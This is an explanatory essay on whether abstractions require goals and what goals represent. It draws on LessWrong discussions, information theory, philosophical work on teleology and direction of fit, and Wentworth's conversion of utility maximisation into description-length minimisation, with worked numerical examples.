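# What goals represent, and whether useful abstractions need a purpose

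## The dispute over goals and abstraction

An abstraction is a description that leaves out detail. The word "tree" covers billions of individual plants, and the temperature of a gas summarizes the motions of all its molecules. An agent is anything that picks actions to bring about outcomes, such as a person, an animal, or a program. Every agent relies on abstractions because the world holds far more detail than an agent can store. People tend to confuse two questions about goals and abstractions. One is whether an abstraction can be useful apart from any purpose. The other is whether a goal is itself an abstraction and, if so, of what.

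People who argue about goals and abstraction often use the terms "map" and "territory". A map is a representation, and the territory is the part of the world it describes. John Wentworth's *What is Abstraction?* (2019) uses the example of a street map of New York City. The map doesn't show potholes, water mains or building facades, but a reader can still use it to work out whether the shortest route from Times Square to Central Park starts along Broadway.

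### The argument from usefulness

On 10 January 2022 a user of LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, posted a short argument that abstractions always depend on goals. dkirmani (2022), in *No Abstraction Without a Goal*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. An abstraction has more possible inputs than possible outputs, so it has to shed information.
2. What it sheds is the useless information, and what it keeps is the useful information.
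3. Information is useful only if someone or something is pursuing a goal.

In dkirmani's example, a scout tells his general how many bombers are in the enemy's hangar but doesn't mention the bluejays he saw. He knew about both, and left out the birds because they had no bearing on the war. dkirmani generalises that whenever people condense information, what they leave out is less relevant to the goal than what they report.

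The premise that abstractions shed information is close to a definition, and the premise that usefulness needs a goal is at least plausible. Most of the dispute is over the middle premise, that abstractions keep what is useful. Scouts do keep what is useful, and so, mostly, do the brains of animals that have survived, but it is disputed whether abstractions in general do.

### Bits, codes and preferences

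The replies to the post use ideas from information theory. Mathematically, an abstraction is a many-to-one function that maps detailed states to a smaller set of descriptions, so that several states share a description. Every arrangement of the hangar with twelve bombers in it maps to "twelve", whatever the bombers' paint and wherever the mechanics are standing, so nobody can recover the arrangement from "twelve" alone.

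Compression means writing a shorter description. Lossless compression allows the original to be recovered exactly. For example, a text file takes less space if common letters get short codes and rare letters get long ones, and a decoder can still restore every character. Lossy compression permanently discards some detail, as when a program rounds off the colours in a photograph.

Suppose the scout radios one of four messages about an airfield: empty (probability 1/2), fighters only (1/4), bombers only (1/8), or both (1/8). The ideal code length for a message of probability p is −log₂ p bits, so the best code uses 1 bit for "empty", 2 for "fighters only" and 3 for each of the others. The average length is 1.75 bits. This is the entropy of the message, H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), the smallest average number of bits needed to describe a random outcome. A radio operator who wrongly thought the four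 messages equally likely would use 2 bits for each, an average of 0.25 bits more than necessary. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)], where p is the true distribution and q is the one the operator assumed when designing the code.

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The general's might give 10 to victory with the city intact, 3 to victory with the city in ruins and 0 to defeat. The formulas for entropy, code length and KL divergence include no term for preference.

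### The replies

One commenter on the post saw no need for goals, and described abstraction as a compression algorithm that an agent needs because its computing power is limited. Research on decision-making supports the part about limits. *The Value of Abstraction*, by Ho, Abel and colleagues, traces the need for abstraction to the time and experience it takes to learn about an environment, and the memory and thought it takes to plan in it. These requirements grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and abstractions keep the growth manageable. But a limit on memory explains only why the scout must drop something, not why he drops the bluejays in particular.

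The thread gave more or less that answer. Abstractions such as "tree" and "bird" are very lossy, and anyone who compresses with losses has to ask which information they value. (Information theorists express the answer as a distortion function, which scores how bad each error is.) In the radio example, if the channel carries only a single bit, the scout has to sort his four messages into two groups. There are seven ways to do this. Separating "empty" from everything else conveys the most information, a full bit. But the general wants to know whether there are bombers, and the grouping that tells him conveys only about 0.81 bits. So it is possible to choose a summary without considering goals, by keeping as many bits as possible, but here that rule gives the general the wrong one.

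The example in the thread was a photograph in which each pixel has red, green and blue intensities of eight bits each. Rounding all three to even numbers saves three bits per pixel, and a viewer hardly notices. The commenter who gave the example took the rounding as evidence of a goal, that of making a picture for someone to look at. Another commenter replied that the high-order bits, which carry the large differences in intensity, matter to more than human viewers. Two photographs of the same object, or two pieces of cloth from the same dye vat, tend to agree in their high-order bits and differ in their low-order ones. This commenter allowed that an agent could care about only the low-order bits, but said it would be a really strange agent.

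This reply is good because it gives a reason for keeping the high-order bits that does not depend on any particular viewer's taste. Entropy alone could not provide that reason, because a noisy low-order bit can carry as much entropy as any other bit. However, the reply does not explain why an agent with no goals would act on that reason.

dkirmani had anticipated something similar. Wentworth had proposed, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020), that an abstraction of some chunk of the world is a summary of whatever in it bears on things far away. That definition contains no goal. dkirmani's answer was that coarse modelling of distant objects is often a subgoal of the organisms that natural selection favours. A commenter then turned the scout against the post: the bombers are simply better than the bluejays for predicting most of the far future, such as who will control the land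 and how much will still be standing. A defender of the post objected that a person who asks who owns the land already cares about land. The commenter answered that ownership matters for prediction because owners set policies, and policies affect a great many other things.

I think the two were stuck on how to count effects on the future. Bombers affect more of the future than bluejays if we count the variables people ordinarily track. Whether they do on every reasonable way of counting is a question about physics and statistics, which the scout cannot settle.

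A simpler and stronger objection to the post's title is that a lossy function can easily be built with no aim at all. There are 115,975 ways to sort ten states into groups, all but one of which lose information by merging at least two states, and a random number generator could choose among them. Another commenter asked what goal could be behind an abstraction that covers both bombers and bluejays. The defence was that most such functions are useless to any given person because that person's goals take up a small part of the space of possible goals, but that each function still makes some regions of that space more likely than others. This is wrong for a function chosen at random, because although one can always imagine a goal it would serve, no such goal played a part in producing it.

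### Three claims in one slogan

The thread runs together three claims that need separate treatment:

1. Every abstraction reflects a goal.
2. Every useful abstraction serves some purpose.
3. Agents with different goals need different abstractions.

dkirmani's title asserts that every abstraction reflects a goal. The premises, once one restricts them to cases where they hold, support only the claim about useful abstractions, and that claim has no consequences for useless ones. A critic in the thread made this objection, saying that one can hold that useful abstractions must serve a purpose without holding that all abstractions are useful.

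A defender of the post replied to this critic with a weaker but better claim. If optimisation shaped a system, then learning which abstractions the system uses should change our beliefs about its goals. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, and the size of the change depends on how much more likely the abstraction is under one goal than under another. Another commenter noted that any arrangement of information unlikely to arise by chance would support the same inference, so it has little to do with abstraction in particular. The inference can also be very weak. A commenter on Wentworth's 2019 post observed that object permanence, the idea that things continue to exist when out of sight, might help with any goal in the real world. Finding it in an agent is therefore almost no evidence about the agent's goals, but finding the concept of a Golgi apparatus, a structure inside cells, would narrow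 them down much more.

Object permanence also shows that one abstraction can serve many purposes, so the claim about useful abstractions does not imply that different goals need different abstractions. In an example from another comment on Wentworth's post, two friends want to maximise the number of DNA strings whose MD5 hash is a prime number (an MD5 hash is a number that a standard algorithm computes from a string, with no visible relation to the string's content). They would want a word for such strings, and the commenter offered "ana". Hardly anyone else has a use for the word, so an agent's goals sometimes affect which abstractions it needs. But the reply was that writing DNA as a string of four symbols helps with a very wide range of goals. The two friends need that abstraction as much as a doctor does. How often agents share abstractions is an empirical question. Wentworth's natural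 abstraction hypothesis is that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on roughly the same concepts, which would mean that agents share them often.

The view that abstractions are for purposes is consistent with the view that a single abstraction may serve many purposes, and Millidge (2021) holds both in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*. He judges an abstraction by how well it answers the questions one wants to ask. A frictionless plane is adequate for calculating how fast a block slides, so long as friction makes little difference to the answer, but not for calculating how much the block heats up. To measure an abstraction's error, Millidge takes the least committal guess about the whole system that fits the abstraction, compares the answer this guess gives to each question with the true answer, and averages the KL divergences, weighting each question by its probability.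 Purpose enters the measure through the choice of questions and their weights.

Yet Millidge also expects some abstractions to do well on many lists of questions at once, and in a limiting case the choice of list doesn't matter. The mean and variance of a normal distribution determine it completely, so a general and an ornithologist with quite different questions about it would want the same two numbers. In practice, too, people seldom begin with the questions. They develop concise abstractions that can answer many of them, as Wentworth observes in *Public Static: What is Abstraction?* (2020).

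### Whose purpose, when, and how specific

The claim that every useful abstraction serves some purpose is still true, but trivially so, because "useful" already means useful for something. *Abstraction*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, includes "your purpose" in its definition of abstraction, which makes even the broader claim that all abstractions serve a purpose true by definition.

In a 1997 report on how engineers use the words "model" and "abstraction", Peter Ladkin treats abstraction as a three-part relation in which A is an abstraction of B for purpose P. He shows that if B is left unspecified, so that A need only be an abstraction of something, every schematic sentence counts as an abstraction and the word no longer distinguishes anything. For example, if one replaces "F" in the sentence "all Fs are G" with a compound such as "F or H", the original sentence is an abstraction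 of the result. The same kind of replacement works on any schematic sentence and for any purpose. The phrase "useful for some purpose or other" leaves P unspecified instead, with much the same effect.

To say what an abstraction is useful for, one must say whose purpose it serves. If the general's scout returns with a poem about nature, he has condensed what he saw, but a defender of the post inferred that the scout's goals were poorly aligned with the general's. On that reading, the poem is useful to the scout but not to the general. The question is harder for evolved creatures, because natural selection shaped the abstractions they use. One commenter held that selecting an abstraction implies a goal but using it does not, and then doubted whether selection processes have goals, exactly.

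Whether information is relevant to a goal can also change over time. A list of local wildlife doesn't help an army win a war until the enemy attacks the supply train and the army has to hunt. The commenter who described this case concluded that nearly anything can be relevant to any goal in some circumstance. The defender admitted overstating the claim and argued instead that relevance is a matter of degree, with the bombers more relevant to victory than the wildlife. That seems right, but a purpose found later does not explain why the scout made the list. Wentworth ran into the same difficulty with the New York map. If we can choose the questions after seeing what the map contains, anything can be an abstract map of anything, and he called this "cheating".

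It is also unclear how specific the purpose has to be. Asked what goal "tree" serves, a defender of the post suggested running to the nearest tree and climbing it to escape a charging rhino, but that goal already includes the concept of a tree. To explain the concept, a goal would have to be one that an agent could have without it, such as staying alive. Staying alive, however, is so general that it would explain "rhino", "river" and "Tuesday" equally well. dkirmani's answer to the prediction-based definition has the same weakness. If modelling distant things is a subgoal that many kinds of organism share, then the resulting abstractions do have a purpose, but that purpose hardly distinguishes one organism from another.

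### Whether a goal is itself an abstraction

The commenter who saw abstraction as compression for a limited agent had added that a goal might be just another abstraction, part of the agent's internal map of the world. Another commenter offered President John F. Kennedy as a counterexample. On 25 May 1961, in a speech quoted in The Space Review's *Urgent national needs*, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. The second commenter pointed out that Kennedy was not representing anything already true, since there had been no landing for his words to compress.

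If the scout reports twelve bombers and the hangar holds fourteen, he has made a mistake and should correct the report. When Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, nobody was on the Moon, but that was a reason to build a rocket rather than to correct his sentence. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

Still, Kennedy's sentence does not specify the astronaut, the landing site or the design of the spacecraft, and an enormous number of possible histories would have satisfied it. A utility function that represents the goal by assigning 1 to each of those histories and 0 to all others is many-to-one, so it fits the earlier definition of an abstraction. A goal can therefore be an abstraction in the formal sense without being a map of anything that exists. Its inputs are possible outcomes, and it does not show which of them is actual.

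The Kennedy example shows that the territory of a goal is not the world as it stands when someone adopts the goal. A goal might instead describe the range of outcomes that would satisfy it, or a model of a world that the agent would prefer to this one. It might also summarise something that already exists, such as the rewards an agent has received or the choices it has made, much as "twelve" summarises what is in a hangar.

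## How a goal can be about something that does not exist

Kennedy's goal was about an event that lay years ahead and might never have happened, yet it affected what engineers did in the meantime. The landing itself can't have caused their work, since causes do not come after their effects. The philosopher Pasnau discusses an older version of this puzzle in Thomas Aquinas, who considered the objection that an end cannot be a cause because causes come first and ends come last. Aquinas answered that an end comes last in execution but first in the agent's thoughts. Pasnau finds it unclear what Aquinas meant because the answer is so short, but one could read it as conceding that the end itself causes nothing. On that reading, the cause is the thought of the end, which already exists.

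### Purpose without thoughts

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to explain purpose using only an object's inputs and outputs, so that one account would cover animals and machines. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully, but a clock doesn't, whatever its maker intended, because its orderly movement isn't directed towards a final condition.

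The torpedo works by negative feedback. Signals from the target show how far off course the torpedo is, and the steering acts to reduce that error. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought people lift a glass of water in much the same way. In patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. A machine that overcorrects its errors swings in the same way. They suggested that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, because nothing can reach a goal without some signals from it.

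Some of their own examples fit this claim poorly. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nothing it sees after the strike begins can change the movement. They classed the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, which is hard to reconcile with the general claim unless signals received before the strike count. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. The cat receives signals from the mouse but none from their meeting, which hasn't happened yet.

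### The empty mousehole

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to the paper in detail. He noted, for instance, that a motionless object would count as "behaving" if other things moved around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complained that he emphatically objected to almost everything in their paper. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, a survey of philosophical work on goals and functions, credits Taylor with raising the problem of missing goals in a second 1950 paper. The problem is that behaviour can have a goal that the agent never reaches, and even one whose object never exists, as when scientists search for a chemical element that isn't there.

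Astronomers spent decades looking for Vulcan, a planet that did not exist. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit, perhaps a planet, was disturbing Mercury's motion. Einstein explained the motion in 1915 with general relativity. No light from Vulcan ever reached a telescope, so feedback from Vulcan cannot explain where astronomers pointed their telescopes. They did get some feedback, since they moved on whenever they found a patch of sky empty, but a patch full of known stars is "empty" only relative to what someone is looking for.

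The philosopher Israel Scheffler showed that failure also makes it hard to say what the goal was. In his example, described in Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024), a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The crouching fits both the hypothesis that the cat is after a mouse and the hypothesis that it is after a bird. An account based on observed behaviour could normally settle this by noting which outcome the cat keeps reaching by different routes, but here the cat doesn't reach any outcome.

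The obvious repair is to say that catching a mouse is the cat's goal because the cat would have chased a mouse if one had come out. This doesn't identify the goal as narrowly as one would like, since the cat would probably have chased a small bird too. *Teleology* raises a further difficulty with another of Scheffler's animals, a dog shut in a cave and pawing at the door. We would expect the dog to leave if the door opened. But suppose it is freezing outside, and when the door opens the dog feels the cold on its nose and decides to stay. Its goal was to get out, but it is false that it would have left. One can add the condition that the dog's goal doesn't change, but then the explanation of goals relies on goals. Something also has to make it true that the dog would leave in better weather, and the natural candidate is that it wants to get out.

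### A representation that already exists

The standard answer is close to the one Aquinas suggested. The agent already has a representation of the missing object, and this representation, rather than the object itself, causes the behaviour. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that on this view an agent acts because of its intention to bring the goal about, so no future event has to act on the present. Likewise, if the cat at the mousehole has an internal state that represents a mouse, then its goal is a mouse, whether or not one ever appears.

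Some versions of the answer don't require conscious thought. The biologist Ernst Mayr gave the same role to evolved programs, mainly in DNA, which exist before the processes they guide. *Teleology* describes Frederick Adams's proposal that a thermostat represents its target temperature by the position of its dial. On this view, the thermostat gets feedback by comparing the room's temperature with this internal target, even if the target temperature doesn't occur anywhere.

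This does not explain what makes a dial's position represent a room at 20°C. A thermometer reading might represent 20°C because rooms at that temperature normally cause it, but a room that has never reached 20°C cannot have caused the dial's position by being at 20°C. Some critics hold that a thermostat represents things only metaphorically. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, worried instead that appeals to intention cover too few cases. He regarded a tadpole's development into a frog as goal-directed, but saw no useful sense in which the tadpole's genetic material resembles a belief or a desire.

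*Teleology* explores an alternative that does without representation. Sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, so a property can be directed at an outcome that never occurs. Perhaps some systems have goals because they have powers like this. That would explain how a missile can have a target it never hits. However, the proposal treats the directedness of powers as basic and does not explain it further. It is also unclear what power an agent could have to bring about something impossible.

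In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Franz Brentano argued that every mental state is about something. When people judge, they affirm or deny something, and when they desire, there is something they desire. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, which covers far more than intending to act. The object of a mental state does not have to exist. A child can look for a ball that doesn't exist but can't kick it, because kicking requires both the child and the ball to exist. Brentano later concluded that thinking of something only resembles a relation, because only the thinker has to exist.

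If Brentano is right, a desire to find Vulcan is no stranger than a belief in Vulcan. But then being about something can't be what makes a mental state a goal, since beliefs are about things too. An astronomer in 1870 might have believed that Vulcan orbited the Sun inside Mercury's orbit and also wanted it to be there. Both the belief and the desire were about the same nonexistent planet, so something else must explain why only the belief was mistaken.

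### One list, two uses

Many accounts of the difference begin with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. Suppose both say "butter", but the man has put margarine in his basket. The detective can correct his mistake by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. If the shopper made the same change to his own list, he would still have bought the wrong thing.

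John Searle applied this contrast first to speech and then, in *Intentionality* (1983), to states of mind. Beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit, so the mind is supposed to match the world. Desires and intentions have a world-to-mind direction of fit, so the world is supposed to come to match the mind. Searle calls the conditions under which the match holds a state's conditions of satisfaction. These conditions explain what a goal is about when its object does not exist. The goal of finding Vulcan is about the situation in which someone finds a planet inside Mercury's orbit. One can describe that situation, and check whether it has come about, without assuming that the planet exists.

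"Supposed to match" still needs explaining. The two lists contain the same words, and neither corrects anything by itself, so the difference must lie in how the two men use their lists or in what they would count as a mistake.

Lloyd Humberstone, in *Direction of Fit* (1992), explains the difference between belief and desire by people's intentions about their own attitudes. Someone who believes that p has a background intention not to believe p if p is false. Someone who desires that p has a background intention that p be true, given that they desire it. So the detective intends his list not to say "butter" unless the man bought butter, and the shopper intends to buy butter given that his list says so. Each takes one side as fixed and intends to make the other match. This explains mistakes well, because a detective who leaves a false entry in place has failed at something he was trying to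 do.

Michael Smith, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), distinguishes beliefs from desires by what they tend to do. When p appears false to someone, a belief that p tends to disappear, while a desire that p tends to persist and disposes the person to bring p about. A hungry dog that believes there is food in its bowl will stop believing it on seeing the bowl empty, but it will still want food there and may bark at its owner to get it. Smith's account doesn't require the dog to have views about its own beliefs, so it is easier to apply to animals than Humberstone's.

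### Objections to direction of fit

David Sobel and David Copp object to both accounts in *Against Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire* (2001). Against Smith, they ask what it means for p to "appear" false. If it means that the person believes p is false, the account uses belief to explain belief. If it means only that p looks false, many beliefs survive that appearance. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, but a person who has measured them still believes they are equal.

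People also keep some beliefs despite strong evidence against them, and lose some desires as soon as things go badly. A half-hearted football supporter may stop wanting the team to win once it is three goals down. By Smith's test, this desire looks rather like a belief.

Smith's wording allows for exceptions, since he describes only what beliefs and desires tend to do. A defender can add that these tendencies belong to a larger pattern. The supporter lost the desire on learning the score, but until then it led them to buy tickets and shout at the referee, whereas a belief that the team would win might have led to a bet. This is a reasonable reply to odd cases, but it makes direction of fit a summary of many differences between belief and desire rather than a simple test for telling them apart. A defender could also restrict the account to rational people, who drop beliefs when the evidence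 goes against them. That handles the stubborn believer, but it relies on a standard for what people ought to believe, which Smith's description of tendencies didn't seem to require.

Humberstone's account has the opposite problem. Infants and dogs seem to believe and want things, but it is doubtful that they have intentions about their beliefs. Intentions also have a world-to-mind direction of fit, so the account explains direction of fit using states that already have one. A defender could accept this and say that the account describes how belief, desire and intention are connected without reducing them to anything simpler. The account could then still describe reflective adults, but it would not help explain what goals are without already assuming intentions.

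Kim Frost's *On the Very Idea of Direction of Fit* (2014) makes a more radical objection. Theories of direction of fit usually assume that a single relation of fitting can run either way, and Frost argues that there is no such relation. Searle's own treatment of intention gives some reason to take this seriously. Suppose the shopper forgets the butter, and a neighbour happens to drop some into his basket. His basket now matches his list, but on Searle's account he hasn't carried out his intention to buy butter, because an intention has to cause the action that satisfies it. The detective's belief that there is butter in the basket is true if the butter is there, however it got there. So the success of an intention does not seem to be the same relation as the truth of a belief, run in the opposite direction.

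If Frost is right, it is a mistake to treat beliefs and goals as mirror images. The shopper and the detective still differ, though, and any replacement for the theory would have to explain why rewriting the list helps only one of them. The modest version of the idea relies only on that difference. When a representation and the world do not match, some uses of the representation require changing it, and others require changing the world. This version allows a representation to have more than one use, and Ruth Millikan has argued that some simple signs both describe and direct.

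The modest version needs no more machinery than a thermostat, which has a sensor and a dial. In a room at 17°C, a sensor that reads 25°C needs repair, but nothing is wrong with a dial set to 20°C, and the heating comes on. It is debatable whether either state is a "representation", but the mechanism treats the two kinds of mismatch differently.

### Four tests of "does not yet exist"

It is tempting to say that beliefs are about what exists and goals are about what does not yet exist.

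A goal can be about a future event, but being about the future is not enough to make a state a goal, because predictions are about future events too. When Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, the landing did not yet exist, and the work consisted of bringing it about. A sceptic who predicted that year that nobody would reach the Moon by 1970 also had a view about events that did not yet exist. When Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, the sceptic had to change his mind. If the rocket had blown up instead, that would not have shown Kennedy's goal to be false, and NASA could have tried again.

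A goal can be about something that could never exist, not just something that does not exist yet. Ancient geometers wanted to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass and finitely many steps. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square needs a side of length √π. Starting from a length of 1, a straightedge and compass can produce only lengths obtained by repeated addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. All such lengths are algebraic, meaning that each is a solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that π is not algebraic. If √π were algebraic, its square would be too, so √π is not algebraic either and nobody can construct it.

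Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, spent years on the problem anyway and published several supposed solutions. He plainly had a goal, because when a construction failed, he changed it to fit his aim, as a shopper changes what is in the basket to match the list. His case is also hard to explain if goals are defined by what an agent would do on succeeding, since he could not succeed in any possible situation.

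Someone who understands Lindemann's proof that the circle cannot be squared with compass and straightedge will usually stop trying to square it, so evidence affects goals, though not in the same way as it affects beliefs. The proof shows that Hobbes's belief that he had squared the circle was false. It also shows that his goal was hopeless, which is a reason to give it up but does not make the goal false.

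A goal can be about an outcome that already exists. If a thermostat is set to 20°C and the room is at 20°C, the heating is off and there is no error to correct. The thermostat still has its target, because the heating will come on if the room cools. People have many goals of this sort, such as staying healthy or keeping a friend. The thermostat's goal can also be described as being about the next hour, which has not happened yet, but this doesn't distinguish it from a forecast that the room will stay at 20°C. They differ in what happens if the room cools, since the thermostat turns on the heating to meet its target, while nobody would turn on the heating to correct a forecast.

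Maintenance goals raise a separate difficulty, because many ordinary objects also return to a steady state. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a marble in a bowl with the kidneys and muscles that keep mammals' blood at about 90% water. Both systems return to the same state after a disturbance, by various routes, yet few people would say that a marble has a goal. Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring a goal-directed system to have independent variables. Bedau replies with a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature. Temperature and gravity vary independently, but this pendulum has no more of a goal than an ordinary one. Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't work either, because a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it meets that condition. Bedau considers several more conditions and concludes that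 the approach fails because it tries to describe goals without mentioning value.

Direction of fit suggests another way to separate the thermostat from the marble. The thermostat compares a reading of the room's temperature, which can be wrong, with a setting, which the room may not match. The marble rolls downhill without a reading or a setting. A drawback of this distinction is that the body's regulation of water may not meet the thermostat's standard. Bedau points out that the kidneys and muscles respond directly to the concentration of water in the blood. Unless something in the body also stands for the right concentration, the system has a goal only in a looser sense, without a goal representation.

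A woman who wishes she had never sold her house wants the past to be different. Her wish doesn't match the facts, but that doesn't make it a mistake, so it has the same direction of fit as a desire. But she can't change the past, and a wish that plays no part in guiding action isn't a goal. She may adopt the goal of buying the house back, but that is a different outcome from never having sold it.

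Most people can't have goals about past events because they believe they can't affect the past, but someone who believed otherwise could. Michael Dummett, in *Bringing About the Past* (1964), imagines a father who hears that a ship sank two hours ago and prays that his son was among the survivors. If the father believes that God knew in advance that he would pray, he can regard his prayer as a way of helping his son two hours earlier. His belief may be false, but he is acting to bring about a past event, much as Hobbes acted to bring about an impossible one.

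Goals are usually about the future because agents usually believe they can influence only the future. A goal differs from a forecast about the same event in its direction of fit. An idle wish has the same direction of fit as a goal, but a goal also helps to guide what the agent does.

### A goal as a way of sorting outcomes

A goal also leaves out details. *Teleology* gives the example of someone who thinks of a pint pot as being somewhere on the bar, but not anywhere in particular on it. A real pot has an exact position, which the thought leaves out. This is different from chance. Physicists who fire an electron at two slits can't predict where it will land, but they are uncertain about which of several definite things will happen, and haven't left out a detail. A barman who wants the pot on the bar is like the thinker, because the pot has to end up in one exact place and he doesn't mind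 which.

This is why the utility function for Kennedy's goal, with its 1s and 0s, counted as an abstraction. The same kind of function can represent any all-or-nothing goal. It is defined on the set Ω of possible outcomes, each described in full detail. It divides Ω into two groups and gives all outcomes within a group the same value, however much they differ. Goals that allow for better and worse results need more groups.

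Suppose the shop in Anscombe's example sells eight products and nobody buys more than one of each. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible baskets, counting the empty one. If the shopper's list is "butter, bread" and he is free to add other things, any basket with both satisfies the list, whether or not it also has jam. The list divides the 256 baskets into two groups, 64 that satisfy it and 192 that do not.

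Suppose the detective sees only two items and also writes "butter, bread". His note divides the baskets in the same way as the shopper's list. But he uses it to report that the actual basket is one of the 64 that contain both items, and if all the baskets were equally likely beforehand, a true report gives his client log₂(256/64) = 2 bits of information. The shopper's list doesn't report which group the basket is in. Before the shopper goes shopping, his basket is empty, so it is one of the other 192.

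Someone who finds the list can still learn from it what the shopper will probably bring home, and if he always buys what is on his list, it is excellent evidence. Kennedy's speech was also evidence that there would be a Moon landing. But the list and the speech are evidence only because of facts about the shopper and the United States, and those facts are not part of the goal. If the shopper loses his wallet, he comes home with nothing, even though his list is the same and divides baskets in the same way.

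The division of outcomes does not capture everything about a goal. If Ω contains only outcomes that are really possible, then none of them satisfies the goal of squaring the circle or the goal of trisecting every angle with a straightedge and compass, because both are impossible. The two goals would then be the same function, which assigns 0 to every outcome, even though Hobbes would have drawn different figures in pursuing each. One can fix this by letting Ω include every outcome that the agent has not ruled out, so that Hobbes's Ω includes some in which he succeeds.

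A similar problem arises when an agent has two names for one thing. George Orwell was the pen name of Eric Blair. A reader who doesn't know this may want to meet Orwell and have no wish to meet Blair, although in every real outcome where she meets one, she meets the other. Her goal depends on how she represents Orwell as well as on which outcomes would satisfy it.

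## Goals written as models of a preferred world

A shopping list only separates the baskets that satisfy it from those that don't, while a utility function can also rank a basket with only butter above an empty one. Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) shows how to turn a utility function into a probability distribution, the same kind of object that a forecaster uses to describe the world. Wentworth concludes that anyone who maximises expected utility is in effect trying to make the world look like a particular model.

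### From utilities to code lengths

Wentworth's example, which he takes from Alex Flint, is building a house. Builders can start from many different piles of lumber and end up with much the same house, even if someone moves the lumber ten feet while they work. A code for describing building sites could be designed on the assumption that a site probably has a house on it. This code would give a house a shorter description than a pile of lumber, so the builders' work would shorten the description of the site.

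The general version uses two distributions. M1 is the actual distribution of outcomes, which depends on what the agent does. M2 is the model the agent is steering towards. For a finite set of outcomes with utilities u(x), pick any positive number a and let

P(x | M2) = 2^(a·u(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^(a·u(x)).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal code for M2 describes outcome x in −log₂ P(x | M2) bits, which equals log₂ Z − a·u(x). Averaging over what actually happens gives

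expected length = log₂ Z − a·E[u(x)].

The agent's actions don't change Z or a, so the action with the highest expected utility also has the shortest expected description. The conversion works in reverse too, because the logarithm of the probabilities in M2 is a utility function.

Suppose a builder gives a finished house a utility of 3, a half-built house 2 and a pile of lumber 0. With a = 1, the weights are 8, 4 and 1, so Z is 13.

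| Outcome | Utility | Probability in M2 | Code length in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House | 3 | 8/13 | 0.70 |
| Half-built house | 2 | 4/13 | 1.70 |
| Lumber | 0 | 1/13 | 3.70 |

A plan that is certain to produce a house has an expected utility of 3 and an expected length of 0.70 bits. A plan that is equally likely to produce a house or a half-built one has an expected utility of 2.5 and an expected length of 1.20 bits, so its expected utility is half a unit lower and its expected length is half a bit greater.

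### Resemblance can favour the worse plan

The expected code length is the entropy of M1 plus the KL divergence of M1 from M2. Only the divergence measures how far the world is from resembling M2, so minimising the code length is not quite the same as making M1 as similar to M2 as possible.

| Plan | Expected utility | Expected length | Entropy | Divergence from M2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
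| Certain house | 3 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Coin flip, house or half-built | 2.5 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Exact match to M2 | 2.46 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0 |

A builder who cared only about matching M2 would prefer the coin flip to the certain house. He would do better still by leaving a pile of lumber on one site in thirteen, because that is how often M2 has one. The divergence equals log₂ Z − a·E[u(x)] minus the entropy of M1, so unpredictability lowers a plan's divergence, and one extra bit of entropy offsets a loss of 1/a units of expected utility.

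This problem doesn't arise when people fit models to data. In a review posted under Wentworth's article, Leon Lang compares the result with machine learning, where the model changes to match the world. The learner can't change the world's entropy, so the model that gives the shortest code is also the closest match. Wentworth's agent keeps M2 fixed and changes the world, which can also change the entropy, so the mathematics is different.

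Wentworth points out that if the entropy is fixed, maximising utility is the same as maximising resemblance, because only the divergence is left to minimise. For cases where the entropy isn't fixed, he proposes adding variables until it is. In the builder's case, this means flipping the coin under both plans and including the result in the description of the world. Under the first plan the builder ignores the coin, and under the second he uses it to decide whether to finish. Both plans now have an entropy of 1 bit. The enlarged M2 treats the coin as fair and unrelated to the building, which adds 1 bit to every description. The expected lengths become 1.70 and 2.20 bits and the divergences become 0.70 and 1.20, so the certain house resembles the enlarged M2 more closely.

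Enlarging M2 to include the coin removes the gap, but the building and the coin together now have to match the model, rather than the building alone. Under the coin-flip plan, the building shows how the coin landed, whereas in the enlarged M2 the two are independent, and this mismatch adds the extra bit of divergence. The building alone still matches the original M2 more closely when the coin flip determines what gets built. The "preferred world" now includes a coin that the builder has no preferences about, and it has to include any other source of chance that his plans might use.

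### Whether M2 is a model of anything

The choice of a was arbitrary. With a = 2, the weights are 64, 16 and 1, and the code lengths become 0.34, 2.34 and 6.34 bits. The certain house still has the shortest expected description, and the builder makes the same choices. Wentworth notes that a can be any positive number, and that each value gives a different M2 for the same utility function.

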